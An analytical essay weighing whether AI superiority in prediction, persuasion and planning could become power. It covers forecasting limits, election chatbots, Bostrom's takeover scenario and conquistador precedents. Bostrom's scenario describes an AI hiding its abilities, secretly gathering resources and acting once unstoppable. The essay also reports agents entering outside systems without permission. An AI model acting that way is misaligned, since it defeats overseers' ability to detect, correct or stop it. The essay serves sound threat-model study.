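This is a good objection to stories in which an AI controls a person like a puppet, but a weaker one to persuasion in general. Air molecules move chaotically, yet engineers can predict the pressure in a tyre. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, and that nobody knows how much neural chaos affects behaviour. In the persuasion experiments, the AI changed people's minds without simulating their brains.

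Sotala accepts that predicting further ahead can take exponentially more measurements, and that this may apply to societies as well as weather. But he replies that humans may still be far from the limit this puts on prediction. For example, a 14-day limit hardly matters to someone who can predict only three days ahead.

He also cites a 1992 comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. Weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters perform well, while intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and parole officers perform badly. Shanteau attributes the difference partly to feedback. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon finds out whether the forecast was right, whereas an intelligence analyst faces a different case each time and may wait years to find out. A machine that learned from thousands of past cases might do much better than people where they predict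 badly because they have had little chance to learn.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, where even the best planner must rely on rules of thumb. They point out that Swedish doctors and economists score higher on cognitive tests than chief executives and members of parliament. AI Impacts replies that finding good rules of thumb is also difficult, and that a trade-off between intelligence and qualities such as charisma could explain the Swedish scores. In its view, chaos reduces the advantage of greater intelligence over long periods but does not remove it.

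### Steering without forecasting

Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced upright on a hand will be leaning in a minute, but many people can keep it upright. Suppose the error in its position doubles every second, and the person brings it back to within one millimetre every two seconds. The person then only needs to predict two seconds ahead, and the error never exceeds four millimetres. Without correction, it would grow to about a metre in ten seconds.

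AI Impacts says that controlling a chaotic system requires corrections of the same kind as the disturbances, made faster than the errors grow. By this standard the weather is partly controllable, for example by seeding clouds, but whoever did this would have to adjust their actions daily. In a lecture around 1950, the mathematician John von Neumann seems to have hoped to predict the stable parts of the weather and control the unstable ones. Nobody has come close, because controlling the atmosphere requires measurements and equipment in a great many places.

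Making the surroundings more predictable is sometimes easier than getting better at predicting them. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow lines painted on the floor. People also do this to one another when they sign contracts, which make it easier to predict what a supplier will do next year.

Chaos therefore rules out some plans much more firmly than others. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI's remark slightly changes its listener's tone of voice with the next person they meet, which eventually leads to disaster. No mind could calculate that chain of events in advance. A planner that could watch and correct each step would need only short forecasts. But it would also need continued access to the people and equipment involved, and opponents might be trying to steer events elsewhere.

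### Chollet's nearly round ball

In posts from March 2026, quoted by Noahpinion, François Chollet argues that intelligence has a limit. He calls it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". This fits his definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into skill, since no learner can extract more from its experience than the experience contains. Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, in that further improvements eventually become too small to matter. He thinks smart people are close to the limit, though not at it, and that tools can give them most of a machine's other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory.

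Noah Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier. He writes that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person if asked where to have lunch. This example doesn't show that human judgement is near its limit. Perhaps nobody can choose a restaurant much better than a thoughtful person already does, but Tao may also know little about the restaurants or his companion's tastes.

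Chollet is right that a conversion ratio has a maximum, but the posts contain no measurement of how close people are to it. Yampolskiy (2017), replying to Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near*, similarly argues that limits on intelligence certainly exist but may be too far away to matter in practice. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence is not a quantity like height, but calls the rest of the argument "mostly wrong".

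Small improvements near a maximum can also have large effects. Someone who gets each step of a plan right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, that rises to 90 per cent. Even if no machine could learn more efficiently than a person, a machine could still learn from far more data, just as one engine can do 1,000 times as much work as another that is equally efficient.

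### Hard problems with good enough answers

Computer science provides another argument for a ceiling, because some problems become enormously harder as they grow. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to compare, and with 20 cities he has about 6 × 10¹⁶. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only ten more items in the same time, a small gain like the one in the formula for chaos. The writer Ramez Naam has used this kind of reasoning to argue that AI could not suddenly become vastly more intelligent by improving itself.

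The essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that most such results concern exact answers to the worst cases. People usually need a good answer to an ordinary case. Programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, researchers had by 2007 found a route within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible, which is close enough for a company delivering parcels.

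Gwern also argues that slightly better answers can bring much better results. An investor who earns 8 per cent a year instead of 7 will have 59 per cent more money after 50 years. Gwern also compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak with a 2016 chess program rated 476 points higher. The ratings imply that the program would score about 94 per cent in a single game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Neither player comes close to solving chess, so we can't tell which of them will win from how hard chess is to solve.

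Some problems do require an exact answer. A decryption key that is almost right is useless, and a superintelligence might be no better than we are at breaking a good code by calculation. Gwern points out that intelligence agencies often avoid the calculation by stealing the key or tampering with the computer. Yampolskiy accepts that no machine will ever be able to solve some problems, but notes that a system need not solve them to count as superintelligent.

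In the LessWrong discussion *Complexity no bar to AI*, a commenter replies that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially when it describes approximate answers to average cases. Simulating quantum systems, for instance, is hard in practice as well as in theory. Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, also considers computational hardness a sounder basis for forecasts about AI than intuitions about intelligence. Hardness is certainly better defined, but we also need to know how good an approximate answer has to be, and whether there is a way around the problem, to forecast what a better mind could do.

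### Can AI out-forecast trained people?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made a prediction that can test some of these ideas. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They think many real-world tasks have a high irreducible error, the part of a prediction's error that no method can remove with the available data, and that people are already close to this limit.

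Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the available information makes an event's probability p, and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the irreducible error. For an event with a probability of 70 per cent, even a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and someone who says 80 per cent scores 0.22. A superintelligence with the same information could improve on the second forecaster by only 0.01. With more information, such as private polls, it could do better, because the probability would move closer to 0 or 1.

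ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with superforecasters, people chosen for their exceptional forecasting records. Its questions come from prediction markets, forecasting sites and regularly updated data, such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. Scores are based on squared errors, so lower is better. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been exactly right, that gap would mean the model's were typically off by about 14 percentage points, since 0.14² is about 0.02. The institute extrapolated the trend and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026.

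AI systems have also competed against people in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, whose questions cover politics, economics and other current events. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer of 2025, and in 2026 an AI system won one of the cups.

The win is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim but does not refute it. Even if people are close to the limit of what can be predicted, AI should be able to catch up with them and sometimes finish first. A cup also mixes geopolitical questions with others, and beating individual entrants is easier than beating a trained team with its own tools. The 2025 benchmark result fits their claim, though it predates the strongest current models and also mixes different kinds of question.

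Luck matters a lot in a single tournament. Suppose two forecasters answer 60 independent questions about events that each have a 70 per cent chance of happening. One always says 70 per cent and the other always says 80. The worse forecaster will get the better Brier score about one time in six. It would take roughly 340 questions for the better forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard deviation. To refute the claim that people are near the limit of prediction, AI systems would have to beat well-equipped human teams clearly on several hundred geopolitical questions. If they only matched the human teams, people might be near the limit, or the AI systems might share their blind spots because they learned largely from what people have written.

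## Would better persuasion and planning add up to power?

An AI system that was better than any person at persuasion and planning could gain power in two ways. It could win over millions of people in individual conversations, or it could outwit the governments and companies that opposed it. Political campaigns have already begun using AI to try the first, but most of the voters they contact never reply.

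### From one conversation to an election

The number of votes a campaign wins through conversations is roughly

votes gained = voters × reach × effect × retention,

where reach is the share of voters who have a conversation, effect is the share of those people whose vote it changes, and retention is the share of the changes that last until election day.

Suppose a country has 10 million voters, and a campaign gets 5 per cent of them to talk to its AI system. If every 100 conversations win four votes and a quarter of those last, the campaign gains

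10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.25 = 5,000 votes,

or 0.05 per cent of the total. A system twice as persuasive would win 10,000. The same system would win 100,000 if every voter talked to it, so this campaign has more to gain from a bigger audience than from better arguments. It also has opponents. If a rival reaches equally many people with a system four fifths as persuasive, it takes back 4,000 of the 5,000 votes.

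These numbers are invented, but researchers who study persuasion make the same point about reach. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that most studies measure how far a message moves people who see it and neglect how many people see it. Hackenburg and colleagues add that digital messages differ far more in how many people they reach than in how much they persuade each one. They also doubt that campaigns could easily get people to spend 14 minutes typing about politics without the payment that participants in the experiments received.

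Most of the AI's effect had faded when Hackenburg's team asked participants again months later. A campaign would therefore want to hold its conversations shortly before the vote, when other campaigns are competing for the same people's attention.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) examines how persuasive chatbots are and how much it costs to reach people with them. In the first experiment, some people talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower university fees, and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that they should. Both groups shifted their views by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and both kept about 56 per cent of the change five weeks later. In a second experiment, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive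 than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. Taking into account the cost of getting people to watch or chat, Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods.

At those prices, persuading 100,000 voters would cost $4.8 to $7.4 million instead of $10 million. But Chen and colleagues think a campaign would struggle to buy that many conversations, whereas it can always buy more advertising. The models they tested are also old, and in later experiments newer models beat a campaign advertisement on the same immigration question. That would lower the cost per voter, but it wouldn't make voters more willing to chat.

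### What campaigns tried in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented attempt came before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. A group that supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million voters it considered undecided, inviting them to ask a "virtual assistant" questions. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9 per cent. Taylor won easily, but she might well have won without the texts, and nobody has reported how many votes the assistant changed.

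Even a very persuasive assistant could not have changed many votes. If one reply in ten had led to a new vote for Taylor, which seems generous, she would have gained about 1,000 votes. The texts may have mattered more than the conversations. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds* reports that ordinary campaign texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 American elections. The same effect on 1.1 million people would have meant about 2,750 extra voters, though some of them would have voted for Taylor's opponent.

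Other campaigns may get more replies, but few of those replies seem to turn into conversations. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reports that about 5 to 10 per cent of people respond to AI-assisted political texts. A partner at Vector Political, which sells the service, told her the company had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. Some people talked to its system for hours. Republican campaigns seem keener on these tools than Democratic ones, but both parties use them.

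Researchers have come closest to measuring an effect on voting in experiments they ran during real elections. The think tank AEI, in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, describes one from the 2024 American presidential campaign, in which more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland in 2025. These were controlled experiments, as Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* makes clear, and a move of 3.9 points doesn't mean that 3.9 per cent of people changed their vote, because someone who goes from 10 to 14 out of 100 will still vote for Trump.

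No published field trial seems to have measured how AI conversations affect actual votes. A campaign could run one fairly easily by inviting a random half of its contact list to chat with an AI, then using public records to compare turnout between the two halves. Votes are secret, so to learn how people voted, the campaign would have to ask them, or randomly choose which districts receive invitations and compare the results with those in other districts.

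### Companies that already have an audience

Campaigns have to persuade strangers to start a conversation, but hundreds of millions of people already choose to talk to assistants like ChatGPT and Gemini every week. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that power could pass to the companies that build these assistants, since those companies decide which positions their models will argue for. This could happen even if every campaign had equal access to the best models. They also see a possible benefit, because small charities and activist groups could afford the kind of advocacy that only rich organisations can buy now.

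Suppose half of a country's voters use the same assistant, and a slight slant in its answers persuades one in every 200 of those users to switch from one main candidate to the other. They would make up 0.25 per cent of all voters, and their switch would change the gap between the two candidates by 0.5 percentage points, enough to decide a close election. The assistant could have this effect without being more persuasive than a human canvasser, because it would reach far more people.

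Few people seem to have used assistants this way so far. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports an October survey in which 8 per cent of American adults said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Of those, 40 per cent, or about 3 per cent of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to vote. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* cites another survey, which found that two in five Americans had searched for election information with AI tools. The surveys may have measured different things, since many people see AI summaries in ordinary search results and do not think of them as chatbots.

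How readily assistants recommend a candidate depends on how people ask. For CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), Princeton researchers had about 160 ChatGPT users in five states put a fixed set of questions to their own accounts. Before the November vote, ChatGPT named a better match in 2 of 576 answers when asked whom to vote for. A week after the vote, when users asked whom they should have chosen, it named one in 34 of 616 answers. Most of those answers favoured Democrats. The results are preliminary.

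In a Yale study, about 2,500 regular chatbot users conversed with chatbots in their own way. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* reports that 36 per cent of them asked for help choosing a candidate. Once they had described their political views, ChatGPT recommended someone in 79 per cent of conversations and Claude in 40 per cent. An audit that uses only single, fixed questions can therefore miss most of an assistant's influence. But matching a candidate to a voter's existing opinions is different from changing those opinions, and the Yale researchers did not measure whether the recommendations were biased or whether anyone followed them.

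An assistant can also affect an election by mistake. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots, in which 5.9 per cent of answers about how to vote contained an error that could make someone miss a deadline or a necessary step. About 3 per cent of American adults asked chatbots such questions in 2026. If each of them relied on one answer, these errors would have misled about 0.2 per cent of adults, nearly as large a share as campaign texts brought to the polls in 2018. Most of those misled would probably have heard the right date elsewhere. Better systems should make fewer of these errors, so greater intelligence would reduce this kind of influence.

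Outsiders can audit an assistant, and users can switch to another. Both political parties are also trying to shape what chatbots tell people about their candidates, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. These checks would be weaker if one company had most of the users, or if all the leading assistants had the same slant because their makers had trained them on the same text.

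### Bostrom's route to a decisive lead

Winning an election gives someone a few years in office under laws that still apply to them. That is far less power than Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that would make world domination possible. In his scenario for how an AI might get such a lead, people first build a system that needs their help to improve. It then becomes better than they are at AI research and improves itself. Next, it hides its abilities while it prepares and gathers resources. Finally, it acts openly once nobody can stop it.

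| Stage | What the system needs |
|---|---|
| Human-led research | Enough computing power and data to get close to human ability in AI research |
| Self-improvement | Returns to AI research high enough to sustain the process, and rivals too far behind to catch up |
| Secret preparation | Money, computers and human helpers, and overseers who don't notice |
| Open action | A technology or plan that works against opponents the first time |

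The second stage depends on the gap between the leader and everyone else. Bostrom notes that in past technology races the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead. If AI made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. That lead might be decisive, but the United States did not take control of the world when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders had little wish to fight another enormous war. Bostrom replies that such restraint may be unique to humans. An AI might want something that only total control could provide, and it would not have to hold together a government whose members disagreed.

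We can infer little about a plan's chance of success from its number of stages until we know how likely people are to notice a failure and survive it. If each of the four stages has a 70 per cent chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, the whole plan works only 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, of the time. But there could be many AI systems, and three independent attempts with those odds would give a 56 per cent chance that at least one works. The attempts would probably not be independent, though, because people who discovered the first would look for the next.

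Bostrom's argument also depends on the AI's strategic skill at nearly every stage. The AI has to judge whom to trust, when to hide and when to act, and its opponents may have capable AI systems of their own.

### Is strategy a good use of intelligence?

Barak and Edelman think extra intelligence would help least with strategic skill. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing “3-dimensional chess”*, they accept for the sake of argument that AI will far surpass people in many fields. But they think it is a mistake to compare a superintelligent AI with unaided humans, because people will have AI tools too.

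Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. Both have excellent engineering, so the AI-run company can dominate only if an AI makes a much better chief executive than a well-advised person does, which they doubt. Others can check an engineer's bridge design or software fairly soon, but nobody can judge a chief executive's strategy for years, and by then chance has had a large part in the outcome.

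Their second argument is about training. An AI that learns by trial and error improves only when some of its attempts succeed. If each step of a plan has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, a plan of 1,000 steps will succeed by luck about once in 23,000 attempts. A chess program can make that many attempts, and can go back to an earlier position to try another move, but a company can't relaunch a failed product 23,000 times.

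Barak and Edelman's main evidence about people is that Swedish doctors score higher on the military test than the heads of large companies, who earn three times as much. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1 per cent of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. They think companies paying such salaries would already have hired cleverer people if it were worthwhile.

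Barak and Edelman's test is so demanding that ability could matter a great deal to leadership and still fail it. The calculation that gave a factor of 2.3 for members of parliament gives about the same for the heads of large companies. For company heads to average three standard deviations above the mean, each extra standard deviation would have to multiply a man's chance of getting the job by e³, or about 20.

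In Barak and Edelman's own table, the heads of larger companies scored higher. Their scores were 0.4 standard deviations above average at companies with 10 to 24 employees, 0.6 at those with 25 to 249, and 0.85 at those with 250 or more. This counts against Barak and Edelman's expectation that intelligence matters less when plans are longer and there are more people to coordinate, since running a larger company surely involves both. The best-paid jobs may simply attract the ablest applicants, but in that case boards do seem to value ability, or something that goes with it.

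A reader of the essay objects that an AI would need only one strategy that humans could not match, so showing that most elaborate strategies fail isn't enough. Another points out that scientists also make long-term plans. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Many companies, by contrast, plan only for the next quarter, and many politicians only for the next election. If so, the low scores of chief executives and politicians are weak evidence about long-term planning, because they may not do much of it.

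Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that in the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess program could consistently beat the program alone. Then the programs improved until the person had nothing to add. The same might happen to a human chief executive with AI advisers. Barak and Edelman would reply that business is much less predictable than chess, and that a good adviser can explain its reasons, since checking a solution is usually easier than finding it. Checking works for plans with a short explanation. If the best plans have none, a cautious board would lose business to any rival that followed its AI without checking and turned out to be right.

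The agents that Kirgis and colleagues assigned to open research questions behaved much as Barak and Edelman would expect. They were excellent at engineering but poor at deciding which ideas to pursue and when to stop. However, these failures came from bad judgement in a six-day project, not from unforeseeable events. Better systems might avoid them, and we would need much longer projects to find out whether good judgement keeps helping over years.

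### From chess to Diplomacy

People who expect AI to outmanoeuvre us often point to chess and Go, in which no human can now beat the best programs. Mind Matters (2021) quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who calls games "a very, very unusual thing". Players of chess and Go can see every piece on the board, agree on the rules, know exactly what counts as winning, and have only one opponent, with whom they have nothing to negotiate.

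A program can beat people even when some information is hidden. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker, in which nobody can see the other players' cards. But poker has fixed rules, and a program can quickly play millions of practice hands against copies of itself. Pluribus also didn't need to win anyone's cooperation.

The board game Diplomacy is closer to politics. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Each round, they negotiate in private, then write down their moves and reveal them at the same time. No country is strong enough at the start to win alone, so players need allies, and those allies have no reason except self-interest to keep their promises.

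In 2022 Meta described Cicero, an AI system that could play Diplomacy with people. One part of Cicero used the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player was likely to do, and chose a plan. A language model then wrote messages that fitted the plan. Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average, and finished in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game. The league gave players only about five minutes to negotiate each turn, which probably helped Cicero because it could write quickly and keep track of six conversations at once.

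Cicero won mainly through tactics on the board, the part of Diplomacy most like chess. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen further games and studied the messages and moves. Cicero consistently outplayed the humans, but the humans were better at deception and persuasion.

Researchers have since tested general-purpose language models without special training in Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced software that lets almost any such model play the full game, including the negotiations. The models play against other language models, so the results don't show how well they would manipulate experienced human players. A tournament against strong human players, with days to negotiate instead of minutes, would test strategic persuasion much better than another chess match.

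Even Diplomacy leaves out much of politics. A losing player can't bring in an eighth country, invent a weapon or ask a court to stop the game. *Limits to Learning* argues that a system couldn't practice taking over the world, so it would have to get the necessary experience by trying and failing, and people would see the failures. This assumes that only experience of the same task will do. Lawyers and generals often succeed in new situations because they have handled or read about similar ones. Some conquerors have taken over countries they knew almost nothing about.

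### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even if it starts with few resources, knows little about the place and quarrels within its own ranks. He thinks its technology and cunning need to be better than its opponents', but not enormously better. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with around 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell within about two and a half years. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. Between 1507 and 1515 Afonso de Albuquerque took several of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, including Malacca, which he attacked with a little over 1,000 men.

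Historians put much more weight on disease and local allies. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac within months of his taking power. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall stresses how much the Spaniards owed to indigenous allies. At the siege of the Aztec capital, fewer than 1,000 Spaniards fought beside tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and others who had their own reasons to oppose the Aztecs. Pizarro arrived just as Atahualpa had won a civil war against his half-brother, and an epidemic may have started that war by killing the previous emperor. The conquests also took longer than the famous dates suggest, with an independent Inca state holding out in the mountains until 1572.

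After readers raised the importance of disease, Kokotajlo accepted that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos and disruption. He can still point to Afonso, who got no help from disease because people around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same illnesses as Europeans for centuries. But Afonso achieved less, losing Goa within months of first taking it and failing to take Aden, and he relied on local support too. J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that the Portuguese held ports and sea routes largely because the great land empires of Asia did not much care about them. Controlling those ports gave the Portuguese considerable power, but they did not rule most of the people who lived around the ocean.

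The need for allies is only partly an objection to Kokotajlo's argument. Cortés had to notice that the Tlaxcalans hated the Aztecs and win them over through interpreters, in a country he had just reached. That took the kind of social and strategic skill Bostrom has in mind. An AI with very few resources might also gain power by helping one side in a conflict between people. But the Tlaxcalans also used Cortés, and they kept special privileges under Spanish rule. An AI's human allies would have their own aims too, and could change sides.

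Kokotajlo chose three successes, and we would need to know how many similar expeditions failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida, and four of them survived. If most small invasions ended that way, any one of them was unlikely to succeed, but a world with many AI systems might see many attempts.

No group of conquerors was more intelligent than the people it conquered. Their advantages were ships, steel, horses, guns and practice in earlier conquests. The precedents show that a modest advantage can turn into great power when the other side is divided and surprised. We can't infer from them whether greater intelligence would supply such an advantage, though an AI that was much better at technology research might well develop one.

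### Better judgement, more copies, more speed or more access

An AI system could also gain power without being a better strategist than anyone. Intelligence is only one possible advantage, and defending against the others would require different measures.

| Source of advantage | How it could bring power | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Better judgement | Better plans, inventions and choices of ally | Advisers of similar ability on the other side |
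| More copies | Millions of conversations or tasks at once | Control over computers and electricity |
| Speed | Finishing many steps before people respond | Automatic defences and compulsory delays |
| Access already granted | Direct use of accounts, machines and money | Narrow permissions that people can withdraw |

Speed and the ability to run many copies already explain much of what AI systems do better than people. The system that beat champion debaters tied with them when it had to write at human speed. A campaign's chatbot can talk to 10,000 voters at once, though each conversation might be no better than one with a good volunteer. Unlike a crowd of people, copies also share the same weaknesses, so if one falls for a trick, the rest probably will too.

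In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. These incidents are good evidence that agents can cross boundaries their developers meant them to respect. They are much less informative about grand strategy, because people had already given the agents computers, tools and network connections. A system without these would have had to obtain them first.

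Access may matter most, because people have ordinary reasons to keep granting it. A company that lets an AI approve small payments saves money, so it raises the limit, and its competitors do the same. Barak and Edelman think a sensible board would not trust an AI chief executive blindly, but a board could hand over purchasing one year, hiring the next and pricing the year after, each time because the last step had gone well. The AI would then control a large part of the company without outwitting anybody. Taking that control back would become harder each year, as the people who knew how to do the work retired or found other jobs.
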